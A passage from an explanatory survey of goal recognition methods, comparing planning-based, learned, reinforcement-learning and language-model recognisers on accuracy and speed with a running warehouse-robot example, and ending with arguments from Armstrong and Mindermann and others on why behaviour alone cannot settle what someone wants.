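| Plans again after every observation | 49 | 2,900 | 12,000 | 38.7% | 84.6% |
| Plans when needed and drops goals | 30 | 2,800 | 5,900 | 42.1% | 85.4% |
| Stored paths, by distance | 7 | 170 | 0.04 | 47.9% | 86.4% |
| Stored path signatures | 7 | 330 | 0.03 | 50.7% | 85.9% |
| Signatures with time warping | 7 | 280 | 20.5 | 53.6% | 86.7% |

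Signatures were about 400,000 times faster online than repeated planning, mostly because they do most of the work in advance. Including preparation, repeated planning took about 14,900 seconds and signatures about 330, a factor of 45. That difference comes partly from making fewer planner calls and partly from using a faster planning method. Repeated planning computed how the robot would actually drive within its limits on speed and turning, which took nearly five minutes per call. The paths stored for signatures are smooth curves that only approximate its driving.

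For a robot that has to react, the distinction between preparation and run time matters most. An answer in 0.03 seconds would use very little of the warehouse robot's 1.5 seconds. The version with time warping took 20.5 seconds for six observations, or about 3.4 seconds each, so its more precise answer would come too late.

Accuracy barely differs between the methods because of how the researchers count it. Each answer labels all seven goals, one as "yes" and six as "no". If the recogniser names the wrong goal, it gets two labels wrong, the goal it named and the true one, and the other five right. A recogniser that was wrong every time would still have an accuracy of 5/7, or 71%. If *p* is the precision, then

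accuracy = 5/7 + (2/7) · p.

With a precision of 50.7%, this gives 85.9%, as in the table. Ten more points of precision add less than three points of accuracy. (For repeated planning, the formula gives 82.5%, but the published figure is 84.6%, which would fit a count over eight goals. That may also be why stored paths have higher accuracy than signatures but lower precision.) Precision is what matters to the robot, because it measures how often the goal it acts on will be the right one.

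By that measure, even the fast methods are wrong about half the time. Guessing would be right one time in seven, and the average includes the first observations, when several goals often lie in the same direction. The test conditions made recognition easier, though, because the robot always drove as quickly as it could to one of the listed points.

The order changes on planning problems without a map, such as stacking blocks or delivering parcels. In these problems, a state is a list of facts, and the stored-path method counts how many facts differ.

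| Method | Planner calls | Preparation (seconds) | Online (seconds) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans again after every observation | 125 | 4.6 | 80 | 47.3% |
| Landmarks only | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 44.8% |
| Landmarks and a planner | 30 | 4.8 | 12.5 | 48.2% |
| Stored plans, by differing facts | 8 | 34 | 0.06 | 49.2% |
| Stored signatures | 8 | 61 | 10 | 52.0% |

Signatures lose their speed here because their length grows with the square of the number of facts. A state with 100 facts needs 10,101 numbers instead of seven. The methods differ little in precision compared with how much each one varies between domains, which is around 10 points. Landmarks compare better in this table than their precision alone suggests, because they need almost no preparation.

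### When the goals or the map change

Stored paths cover only the goals and starting points known when they were computed. If the warehouse gets a new packing table, the recogniser has to compute new paths to that table. Going by the StarCraft figures, this would take about 47 seconds, a seventh of the original preparation time. A new starting point requires a whole new set of paths, because every stored path begins at the old one. If workers could enter through any of four doors, the robot would have to prepare four sets, which would take about 22 minutes.

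If somebody moves a shelf, any stored path that ran past it may be wrong, and the recogniser won't detect the change by itself. A worker who walks round the shelf leaves the stored path to her destination and may come close to the path to another one. One could guard against this by checking the scores before scaling them to add up to 1, since an actor who is far from every stored path gets a low score for all goals. A recogniser that replans after each observation adapts at its next call, provided somebody has updated its map. Landmarks can also change with the map, but recomputing them takes a fraction of a second.

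Hurrying the preparation doesn't work well either. Tesch and colleagues repeated their test on ten maps, cutting the time for the search that produces the stored paths from 20 seconds to 5. The average precision of the signature method fell from 60% to 49%, so a robot that quickly rebuilt its paths after every change would lose much of what it had gained from storing them. In a warehouse with fixed shelves and a few destinations, the full preparation can run overnight. On a street, little can be prepared in advance, because the obstacles move and strangers may be going anywhere. Tesch and colleagues suggest replacing the planned paths with recordings of past journeys, which would remove the planner and make the method similar to recognisers that learn from data.

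## Can a trained model recognise goals without planning?

A recogniser that learns from past behaviour also needs a lot of computation, but can do nearly all of it before the actor moves. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until it gives good answers on a set of examples. After that, each answer takes a fixed and usually small amount of arithmetic, with no search for a plan.

Maynard, Duhamel and Kabanza (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning*, compared the two approaches on StarCraft maps with five possible destinations.

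| Recogniser | Preparation | Each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, with the 2010 formula | none | 1 second |
| Path costs computed in advance | 7 seconds | 10 microseconds |
| Simple neural network, one map | 10 seconds | 10 microseconds |
| Image-based network, one map | 10 seconds | 4 milliseconds |
| Image-based network, many maps | 20 minutes | 4 milliseconds |

On a map, looking up stored path costs is as fast as using a trained model, so the speed comes from preparing in advance rather than from learning. Learning helps more where nobody knows how to store the cost of every possible plan. In block-stacking and parcel-delivery problems, a trained network recognised the goal in about a millisecond, while the planner took minutes and sometimes hours.

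The image-based network for a single map was also the most accurate. The program that generated the paths tended to pick the same one of several equally short routes, and the network learned this habit, which a method that only compares path lengths cannot do. Maynard and colleagues argue that people have habitual routes too, so learning them is a real advantage. That seems right, provided the habit also holds where the recogniser is used. The network trained on many maps did little better than guessing when it had seen only the start of a path.

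### One value function per goal

These networks learned from recordings labelled with the true goal. *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022) presents a recogniser, GRAQL, that instead trains a simulated agent for each candidate goal by trial and error. The agent receives a reward of 100 when it reaches the goal and nothing otherwise. It builds up a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate how much reward will follow if it takes action *a* in state *s*. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9.

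On the open grid, an agent that practises reaching A learns that stepping east from (0,0) is worth 100 × 0.9³ = 72.9, because the reward arrives three steps later. Stepping north is worth only 100 × 0.9⁵ = 59.0, because the detour adds two steps. At run time, the recogniser looks up the observed actions in each goal's table, and Amado and colleagues tried three ways of comparing the results:

- add up the values of the observed actions
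- turn the values into a policy and measure how far it is from one that always takes the observed actions
- find the first observed action to which the goal's policy gives a probability of 0.1 or less, and prefer the goals for which this happens latest.

Adding up the values is simple, but it favours nearby goals. After two steps east and one north, fully trained tables give totals of about 227 for A, 171 for C and 160 for B. B gets the lowest total, although it is the only goal for which all three steps lie on a shortest path. This bias matters less if the candidate goals are about equally far away.

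The tests covered stacking blocks, the Tower of Hanoi and a grid, with four candidate goals in each problem. After a tenth of the actions (about one action in these short plans), GRAQL with the second comparison reached a precision of 80% to 90%, compared with 25% to 42% for Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method. However, GRAQL also received the state in which each action took place, which the older method doesn't use, and a position on a grid is much more informative than a move north. A version of GRAQL that received only the actions had an average precision of 23% on the grid, about the same as guessing, though it still did well in the other two domains.

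The practice agents didn't have to be good at their tasks. After 500 attempts per goal, some still strayed on the way, but the values they had learned were enough to tell the goals apart.

Training takes more computation than running a planner once for each goal. If training takes 300 seconds per goal and a planner call takes 2 seconds, training saves computation overall only after 150 calls per goal. For the warehouse robot, training is worthwhile from the first day because it can run overnight. The tables also cover every starting point the practice agents have visited. If workers can enter through any of four doors, the robot needs four sets of stored paths but only one set of tables.

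Researchers call such methods model-free, because nobody has to write down the preconditions and effects of each action. But Amado, Paster Shainkopf and colleagues point out in *A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition* that recognisers based on reinforcement learning assume a simulator that can supply unlimited training data. Building that simulator for a warehouse may be as much work as writing a planning model.

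### Learning from demonstrations

An agent trained with rewards learns an efficient way to reach the goal, which may not be the way the actor usually takes. GRAIL (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) learns the policy for each goal from recordings of actors pursuing it, including any detours and mistakes. In the paper's example, a person leaves home for either a grocery store to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east. Two routes to the store are equally long, but this person always goes north first, through a park. If the person sets off east one morning, a recogniser based only on efficiency rates the two destinations as equally likely, while one that has learned from earlier walks favours the workplace.

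Elhadad and colleagues tried three ways of learning from the recordings. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the actor's action in each recorded state. Generative adversarial imitation learning adds a second network, trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the recordings, and trains the policy until the two are hard to tell apart. The third method, a form of inverse reinforcement learning, also infers a reward function. With all three methods, the recogniser compares the actor's actions with those each goal's policy would have produced in the same states, and picks the goal with the smallest average squared difference.

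The first test recreated the walk through the park in MiniGrid, a simulated world of 9 by 9 squares, with seven training recordings per goal. All three versions of GRAIL had a perfect F1 score of 1, while GRAQL scored between 0.3 and 0.5. F1 combines precision with the share of true goals found. The result probably overstates the need for recordings, because the actor's first step north made the way to the southern goal longer. Extra-cost scoring would therefore have recognised the northern goal without any recordings, and left a tie only when the actor went east. GRAQL may have done worse than extra-cost scoring would have because its practice agents had mostly gone east first for both goals. The test did not include a recogniser that uses a planner.

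In a second test, the actor made pointless turns before every step. The table compares this wasteful actor with one that took shortest paths.

| Actor | Goals | Path seen | GRAQL | GRAIL, cloning | GRAIL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasteful | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Wasteful | 2 | 30% | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Wasteful | 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Wasteful | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
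| Efficient | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Efficient | 2 | 30% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Efficient | 6 | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Efficient | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

GRAIL gained most when the actor was wasteful and there were six goals. GRAQL remained ahead when the actor was efficient and there were two or four goals. Many of these differences are uncertain, because each condition had ten runs and scores varied a lot between runs.

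The other environment was PandaReach, in which a simulated robot arm reaches for one of four positions. Here the baseline was DRACO, which works like GRAQL but uses neural networks so it can handle continuous movement. The recognisers saw only the first 2% of each movement. When the researchers added random noise to the arm's actions, GRAIL's score was up to about 0.4 higher than DRACO's.

GRAIL also took less time to train than GRAQL. In MiniGrid, the cloning version took about 5 seconds per goal, the adversarial version 60 and the third version 240, compared with about 300 for GRAQL. All of them could answer in under a second, which would be fast enough for the warehouse robot.

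In these experiments, the actors in the training and test recordings always had the same habits. A new warehouse worker might walk quite differently from the people the robot learned from, and a recogniser that has learned one person's habits could then perform worse than a recogniser that assumes no habits at all.

### When a new goal appears

GRAIL needs a policy for each goal on a fixed list. If the warehouse gets a new packing table, nobody has walked to it yet, so there are no recordings to learn from. GRAQL can send an agent to practise, but this can take a very long time in more complicated environments. *GRAML* (Shamir and Mirsky, 2025) reports that DRACO needed ten hours to learn five new goals in a simulated car park.

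*ODGR* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2024) named this problem online dynamic goal recognition and divided the work into three stages: learning the environment, adapting to the current list of goals, and inferring the goal from observations. A recogniser can then spend hours on the first stage, as long as the second is short.

One way to shorten training is to train a single policy that takes the goal as an input. In *General Dynamic Goal Recognition*, Elhadad and Mirsky (2025) trained one in a maze of four rooms, choosing a new goal at random for each attempt. After about 2 million training steps, it could head for any point in the maze. A policy for one goal took about 300,000 steps in one run, and in another it had still not learned the task after 2 million. The general policy therefore needs less training than separate policies when there are about seven goals or more, or fewer if some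 single-goal runs fail. These preliminary experiments tested how well the policies reached goals, not how well they recognised an actor's goal. In *General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Elhadad, Morrissey and Mirsky (2026) tested recognition and added a method for adapting to new environments.

GRAML instead learns to judge whether two journeys lead to the same goal. A neural network processes each journey step by step and turns it into a short list of numbers. The similarity of two journeys is exp(−*d*), where *d* is the sum of the absolute differences between their numbers. If one journey becomes (0.2, 0.9) and the other (0.3, 0.7), then *d* is 0.3 and the similarity is 0.74. Training pushes the similarity towards 1 for pairs of journeys with the same goal and towards 0 for pairs with different goals. To add the new packing table, the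 robot needs only one example of a walk there. To infer the worker's goal, it picks the goal whose example is most similar to the worker's path so far.

Shamir and Mirsky tested GRAML on goals it had not seen in training. It needed no time to adapt if an expert supplied examples for the new goals. Without an expert, a planner took about 75 seconds to produce an example for each goal in the grid worlds, and a general policy took 36 seconds to produce all the examples for a problem in the car park. After 70% of the path in the car park, GRAML was right 76% of the time, compared with 54% for a version of DRACO that also used a general policy. GRAQL did slightly better than GRAML in the grid worlds because it had trained on the new goals, and was right 51% of the time after half the path, compared with 44% for GRAML.

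At run time, GRAML took 2.2 seconds to answer in the car park and 5.3 seconds with the robot arm, which would be too slow for the warehouse robot. It may also fail on goals in an area that the training journeys never reached. So it can adapt to a new packing table in a familiar hall, but it might need new training if the warehouse opened another hall.

### Recognising teams

If several actors work together, the recogniser has to infer who belongs to which team as well as what each team wants. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition* (Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi, 2026) gives the example of two drones flying towards neighbouring buildings. The drones may be surveying the area together, carrying out separate tasks or coordinating an attack.

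The test has four agents in two teams of two. Each team builds a tower of two to four blocks from its own set of seven. There are 42 possible towers of two blocks, 210 of three and 840 of four, or 1,092 goals per team. The agents can be assigned to the teams in six ways, so the recogniser has 6 × 1,092² = 7,154,784 combinations to consider after every step.

A single network is used to score every combination of teams and goals. It takes a team and a goal as inputs and gives the probability of each action a team member might take next. For example, the recogniser can calculate how probable agent 2's last move would be if agents 1 and 2 were putting block *a* on block *b*. It adds the logarithms of the probabilities of the observed actions to score that team and goal, then adds the two teams' scores to score the whole combination.

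Because the teams' scores are added together, the recogniser can rule out many combinations at once. Suppose it is searching for the ten best combinations, and the tenth best so far has a score of −12. Under another division into teams, the best score is −6 for the first team and −9 for the second. No combination with that division can score above −15, so the recogniser can skip all 1.2 million of them.

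This method always ranked the same combination first as an exhaustive search, and by the last step it constructed only ten complete combinations instead of 7.15 million. The running time fell only by a factor of 2.4 to 2.9, because the recogniser still had to do at least half of the scoring with the network.

It also eventually identified every team and goal correctly, but often too late to be of much use. With no noise, it identified the teams after 1.6 steps on average, but both goals only after 6.4 of 7 steps. The evidence is limited, since Thomas and colleagues used five recordings for each noise level, with every action fully visible. Their shortcut requires that one team's score doesn't depend on the other team's goal. This is reasonable for builders with separate blocks, but not for police and fugitives, because where the police go depends on where they think the fugitives are heading.

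### Asking a language model

A large language model has learned from so much text that it might recognise goals without training for a particular environment. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*. The prompt contained the planning model, the starting state, the candidate goals and the observed actions. The language model had to score each goal, with the scores adding up to 1, list the goal or goals with the highest score, and then explain its answer.

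The problems came from four planning domains: stacking blocks (about 20 candidate goals), a simple campus domain (two), truck deliveries (about seven) and robots at a dock (about seven). The models saw between 10% and 100% of the actor's actions. For comparison, the researchers ran Pereira and colleagues' landmark method on the same problems. The table pools all the problems, more than half of which are about blocks. "Named", which the researchers call accuracy, is the share of problems in which the true goal was among those listed. All figures are percentages.

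| Recogniser | Named, 10% seen | Named, 50% seen | Named, 100% seen | Precision, 10% seen | Precision, 50% seen | Precision, 100% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45 | 69 | 99 | 39 | 64 | 89 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67 | 77 | 97 | 28 | 54 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 45 | 79 | 15 | 32 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 36 | 45 | 16 | 23 | 32 |

A recogniser can raise its accuracy by listing more goals, because an answer counts as correct if it includes the true one. One that always listed all 20 block towers would be 100% accurate but useless. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model that anyone can download, seems to beat the landmark method when there is little evidence, but it also lists more goals. After a tenth of the actions, it listed 4.9 on average, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. In the campus domain, which has only two possible goals, GPT-4o was 100% accurate at every stage,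 but after a tenth of the actions it listed 1.9 goals on average.

Precision corrects for this by measuring the chance that a goal picked at random from the recogniser's list is correct. Maynard and colleagues had already scored their recognisers this way and criticised the usual practice of counting ties as correct. The landmark method has higher precision than GPT-OSS until the recogniser has seen all the actions, when GPT-OSS overtakes it.

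The landmark method took about 3 seconds per problem, GPT-4o about 10, GPT-5.4 about 16 and GPT-OSS between 98 and 134. GPT-OSS ran on the researchers' own graphics card, while GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 ran on OpenAI's computers, so these times don't show which model is inherently faster. None of the language models would be quick enough for the warehouse robot, but a delay of 10 or 16 seconds might be fine for a robot that helps someone cook dinner.

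### Do language models use the evidence?

GPT-4o was almost as accurate after seeing a tenth of the actions as after seeing all of them, although more evidence should make a recogniser more accurate. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relies on expectations from its training about which goals are likely. These expectations can help when the model has seen few actions, but they don't improve as it sees more. GPT-5.4 made some use of the added evidence, and GPT-OSS used it well.

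The models' explanations support the same conclusion. GPT-4o's explanations often contradicted its scores, and it tended to favour the first goal on the list. GPT-5.4 reasoned better but sometimes lost track. In one problem, it saw every action but still got the resulting tower of ten blocks completely wrong. GPT-OSS usually worked out which facts would be true after the observed actions and counted how many of them each goal required, which is similar to counting landmarks.

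Prior expectations may not be the whole explanation, since it is hard to see what a model could expect about arbitrary towers of lettered blocks. The prompt also asked for the scores before the explanation, so a model that doesn't reason before answering has to produce its scores from dozens of actions without working through them. GPT-OSS produced between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem, while GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200 and GPT-4o about 900. This suggests that GPT-OSS reasoned much more beforehand, which could account for a good part of its lead. Gusmão and colleagues put the scores first so that the models could not adjust them to fit a written argument, and they suggest trying the reverse order. They also suggest renaming the objects and actions, which should worsen a model's results if it depends on familiar names.

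The prompt also failed to mention that some actions might be missing. With actions missing, a block could appear on top of a tower without anyone having picked it up. In one such case, GPT-OSS gave every goal the same score because the sequence seemed impossible. Qwen 3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, sometimes refused to answer for the same reason and often returned nothing. It identified the true goal in only a quarter of the problems, even when given every action.

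GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's most capable model at the time of these experiments. Stronger models have appeared since and may well do better, particularly if they can reason before they answer. A language model could also just suggest which goals are plausible in a kitchen or a warehouse, leaving a planner or a trained policy to check them against the actor's movements. This would use what the model has learned about people's aims without requiring it to track every block.

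## When does the inference give the wrong goal?

A recogniser can calculate correctly and still infer the wrong goal, because actors don't always behave as it assumes. Suppose Alice wants coffee and cereal, but absent-mindedly pours the last of the milk into her coffee. No plan that includes this step can end with a bowl of cereal and milk. The cost c(G, O) is therefore infinite for both breakfasts with cereal, and Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 formula gives them a probability of exactly zero. Alice still wants cereal, and the robot could help by borrowing some milk, but it will fetch the cream cheese instead.

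### Actors who make mistakes

People rarely have trouble with such cases. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tries to explain how they manage. It builds on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' simulated actors, who plan only a few steps ahead and can therefore walk into a dead end. In the new model, the actor may also confuse its goal with a similar one at any step, or recover from an earlier confusion, and it may also do something it never planned.

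In the first experiment, 18 people watched an agent in a maze try to collect one of three gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. In one animation, the agent used its key on the first door on the way to the red gem, without collecting the other keys, and got stuck at the second door. As soon as it opened the first door, people concluded that it wanted the red gem, although they could see that it would never get there. The model that allows for mistakes did the same. The standard model, in which the agent plans perfectly and only occasionally takes a wrong step, shifted probability from the red gem towards a yellow one, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key.

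In the second experiment, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it spelled "paer", people took this for a slip and guessed "pear". The standard model rated "reap" more likely, because "reap" takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

Over all the animations, the full model correlated with people's average judgements at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks, higher than any of the simpler models. But models that allow only for wrong actions did slightly better when the agent's only mistakes in the maze were a few false steps. The standard model also did surprisingly well on short-sighted plans in the block problems, probably because the agent needed only one or two moves to fix them. So the more elaborate model may be unnecessary where mistakes are small and quickly corrected.

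As in Baker and colleagues' experiments, the correlations measure agreement with people. Alanqary and colleagues designed the animations to contain these kinds of mistakes, so the results don't show how often real actors make them. When the researchers asked participants about the last animations they had seen, 30% of those who had watched a mistake in the block problems didn't report one, which suggests that people can allow for a mistake without noticing it.

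A repeated mistake misleads the recogniser more than a single slip. Suppose the warehouse worker walks three metres further than necessary every morning because she doesn't know about a shortcut. With β = 1 per metre, one detour has a weight of exp(−3), or 0.05. If the recogniser treats each morning as an independent slip, five mornings have a combined weight of exp(−15), about one in three million. It will then assign almost all the probability to her wanting something on the longer route. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023), a review, warns that modelling irrational behaviour as mere noise can lead to much worse performance. It also describes a method by Masters and Sardina that measures how rational the actor has been so far and adjusts the formula accordingly. This could lower the recogniser's confidence about the worker's goal, but it would not reveal that she doesn't know about the shortcut.

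### A wrong model of the world

Sometimes the inference goes wrong because the recogniser lacks a fact. On the grid used earlier, suppose a long wall runs just north of the actor's starting row and ends at (2,0), so that nobody can step north before reaching that square. An actor bound for C, due north of the start, now has to go two steps east, one north and two west before it can turn north again. After the first four of these steps, a recogniser with the wall on its map gives C a probability of 0.87, using extra-cost scoring with β = 1. A recogniser that uses the same formula and sees the same steps, but whose map lacks the wall, gives C 0.11 and B 0.79.

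Pereira measured the effect of such gaps in 15 planning domains by marking between 20% and 80% of the preconditions and effects in each model as merely possible and mixing in some false ones. A landmark recogniser that ignored everything uncertain had an F1 score of 0.44 at the lowest level of uncertainty and 0.34 at the highest, where it found only about three landmarks and returned nearly five goals per problem. An adapted version, which also used possible landmarks and added others while it processed the observations, scored 0.75 and 0.65 at the same two levels.

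Most of the improvement came from the landmarks added during observation. Alone, they gave scores of 0.71 and 0.63, so observing what the actor does can make up for much of what the model leaves out. But the test made this easier because the doubtful parts of the model were already marked, and nobody would have marked an omission like the missing wall.

### Goals that are not on the list

On the grid without the wall, the actor could be heading for a fourth place, at (8,4), while the list contains only A, B and C. After six steps east and three north, it is at (6,3). The extra cost is 10 for A, 4 for B and 12 for C. B's weight is exp(−4), or 0.018, so B fits the behaviour poorly. But A and C fit it far worse, so dividing by the sum of the weights gives B a probability of 0.997.

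The division is correct if the list of goals is "exhaustive and mutually exclusive" (Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2021, *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition*). If the actor must want A, B or C, then weak evidence for B is decisive when the evidence for the others is weaker still. But the probabilities only compare the goals with one another, and they add up to 1 however badly every goal fits the actor's behaviour. A designer could add "something else" to the list with a fixed weight of, say, 0.1. At (6,3), "something else" would get a probability of 0.84 and B only 0.15. However, a clumsy actor who wants B would look the same, and the 0.1 is a guess.

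Even with a complete list of possible goals, a recogniser can infer the wrong one if some goals are much more common than others, since nearly all recognisers treat them as equally likely. Gusmão and colleagues instead estimated the priors from past episodes. In block problems where the actor chose one favourite tower half the time, this raised accuracy from 22% to 44% when the recogniser had seen a tenth of the actions. When it had seen every action, the estimated priors lowered accuracy from 100% to 66%, presumably because ties that had included the true goal now went to the favourite. Learned priors may therefore make a recogniser less accurate when an actor pursues an unusual goal, even if they help when it pursues its usual one.

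The more radical solution is to do without a fixed list of goals. The recogniser in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* generates possible goals and then tests them. When someone is stacking blocks to spell a word, it starts with the letters already stacked and samples likely completions from a model of which letters tend to follow which. If "i" is on top of "n" and "k", it might generate "pink". If the actor next puts "t" on top of "p", the recogniser gives "pink" much less weight, because someone spelling that word would not cover the "p" they still need. After every move, it drops some of its less likely guesses and generates new ones.

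The experiment had 100 participants, who each watched eight of the 16 sequences and could guess any English word of three to eight letters. The blocks in each sequence could spell between 145 and 807 words. The first column below shows how much the guesses overlap with people's, where 1 is a perfect match. The figure for people is the overlap between one half of the participants and the other.

| Guesser | Overlap with people's guesses | Average probability given to the true word |
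|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Proposes words and tests them | 0.34–0.35 | 0.15–0.18 |
| Considers every word | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Proposes words without testing | 0.30–0.32 | 0.13–0.14 |

The differences are small. The version that kept only two guesses at a time resembled people most.

This recogniser still depends on a dictionary. If Alice takes out a mug to glue its handle back on, a similar recogniser for kitchens could propose "mending" only if it had learned that mugs and glue sometimes go together. This recogniser also assigns its current guesses probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be as overconfident as any other until it generates a better guess.

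### What one plan per goal can hide

Researchers mostly test recognisers on Ramírez and Geffner's problems or on sets derived from them. In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) object that the plans in these sets all come from planners with similar search methods, and that the tests ignore the different ways of reaching the same goal. A recogniser might score well because it suits the plans those planners tend to produce. They used a different kind of planner to produce five plans for each goal, removed some of the actions at random and gave the rest to Pereira and colleagues' landmark method. In one example, where the goal was a tower that spelled "draw", the method received half the actions and identified the goal correctly for only one of the five plans.

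The table shows the recogniser's precision, in per cent, when a goal counts as recognised only if the recogniser is right for a certain number of the five plans.

| Actions seen | At least one plan | At least three plans | All five plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57 | 31 | 13 |
| 30% | 78 | 61 | 35 |
| 50% | 90 | 80 | 54 |
| 70% | 95 | 90 | 77 |
| 100% | 95 | 95 | 93 |

Abdelwahed and colleagues take the drop from left to right as a sign of planner bias, but some drop is inevitable. A recogniser that was right 80% of the time, independently for each plan, would get all five right only 33% of the time. In the last row, where the five versions differ only in the plan, the choice of plan hardly mattered. In the other rows, the missing actions were also chosen at random, which may explain much of the variation. The study tested only one recogniser, so it cannot show which recognisers the older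 data favour. It does show that one record per goal is too few, because with half the actions visible, the result for many goals depended on which of the five records the recogniser got.

### Can behaviour alone show what someone wants?

Better models and better tests would reduce all these errors. Yet one difficulty would remain even for a recogniser that knew exactly what the actor would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the joint product of two hidden things. One is a reward function *R*, which represents what the actor wants. The other, *p*, is the actor's way of turning wants into actions, including all its biases and errors. If π is the resulting behaviour, then

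p(R) = π.

The recogniser can observe only π, and for every possible *R*, some *p* produces π. Suppose the warehouse worker turns left towards the packing tables every morning. Each row of this table explains that behaviour perfectly.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To reach the packing tables | Takes the best option |
| To stay away from the packing tables | Always takes the worst option |
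| Nothing at all | Turns left regardless |
| To turn left, for its own sake | Takes the best option |

Watching her for another year won't help, because all four explanations predict the same thing every morning. A robot that only has to keep out of her way can use any of them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this to having two physical theories that make identical predictions, where either one will do in practice. With preferences, though, the choice matters as soon as a machine acts on someone's behalf, for example by moving the packing tables closer to her. Armstrong and Mindermann calculate that if the worst possible policy could leave the person 100 units worse off than the best one, then whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function compatible with the behaviour makes it at least 50 units worse than the best.

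One would normally prefer the simplest explanation, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as the one that the shortest computer program can produce. By this measure, the second row is about as simple as the first, even though it seems absurdly contrived. It only needs one minus sign in front of what she wants and another to turn "best" into "worst". The programs for the third and fourth rows are among the shortest of all, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour, which any explanation has to be able to generate.

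A realistic explanation of a person is probably longer than a program that merely reproduces their behaviour, because it also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are errors and how large they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A program that merely reproduces the behaviour can include this effect without labelling it a bias.

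That last step is a conjecture and the weakest part of the argument. Critics have replied that the realistic explanation might also be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, just as the laws of physics and a starting state may be the shortest way to generate everything that follows. This objection is fair for the third and fourth rows, but it doesn't help with the second, which remains within a few characters of the first.

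### What could settle it

People often agree when they judge what others want and what mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions that don't come from observation. One such assumption is that actors mostly do what gets them what they want. It rules out the second row, and goal recognition has relied on it from the start. The assumption is quite safe for inferring that a worker is heading to a table, but less safe for inferring lasting preferences. If someone skips lunch every day to finish work, observers may disagree about whether that is a preference or a bad habit.

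The assumptions may also have to be very accurate. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes a discount rate, the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. Suppose the worker is indifferent between a coffee now and a meal in 50 minutes. She values the meal 194 times as much as the coffee if the rate is 0.9 per minute, but only 13 times as much if it is 0.95. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that with any error in the assumed discount rate or in the model of how actions change the world, however small, the inferred reward function can be almost unrelated to the true one. An error in β is harmless here because it doesn't change which courses of action the inferred reward function ranks above others.

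These are worst cases, so they limit what anyone can guarantee but are weak evidence of what usually happens. Skalse and Abate suggest considering only some kinds of reward function, or combining behaviour with other data. Researchers have also tried to make the assumptions more accurate by learning from data how people turn preferences into behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that one such attempt ran into significant practical difficulties.

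Watching the actor in more varied situations can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a hand so strong that only one pair of cards could beat it. Her opponent has been playing very confidently, and she matches his bet. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the winning pair. In a hand where she knew his cards, her choice would show which she wanted, because she couldn't be misjudging them. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this works with real people, but point out that observers who draw this conclusion are already making large assumptions about her. Varied situations can rule out explanations based on ignorance, but not the possibility that the actor knows everything and still picks the worst option.

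An observer can also look at evidence other than actions. If the poker player were a program, one version might calculate the chance of winning from the cards and match the bet if it is above a half. Another might estimate the chance from the opponent's behaviour and match the bet if it is *below* a half. They act alike in this hand, but anyone who reads the code can tell them apart, provided the names in the code mean what they seem to mean, and a brain has no such names. Asking the player is easier, but her answer is also behaviour, and to interpret it the observer must assume that she is honest and knows what she wants. Even the order of the questions can change what people report about their values.

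### Acting on a confident mistake

A machine that can detect its own uncertainty can ask, wait or slow down. Suppose Alice feels 1 unit of annoyance if the robot asks what she wants, and 10 if it makes the wrong breakfast. The robot should then ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10%. It asks if it is 60% sure, and starts cooking if it is 99.7% sure. But if the robot is right only half the time when it is that confident, starting to cook causes 5 units of annoyance on average, and the robot never asks the question that would have corrected it.

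A more careful planner doesn't solve this problem. Albrecht and colleagues' driving system avoided collisions because it also planned for other drivers' less likely goals, but no planner will do much about a goal with a probability of 0.003. Citing earlier work, Armstrong and Mindermann raise the same worry that a wrong model of what people want can lead to "disastrous decisions with high confidence".

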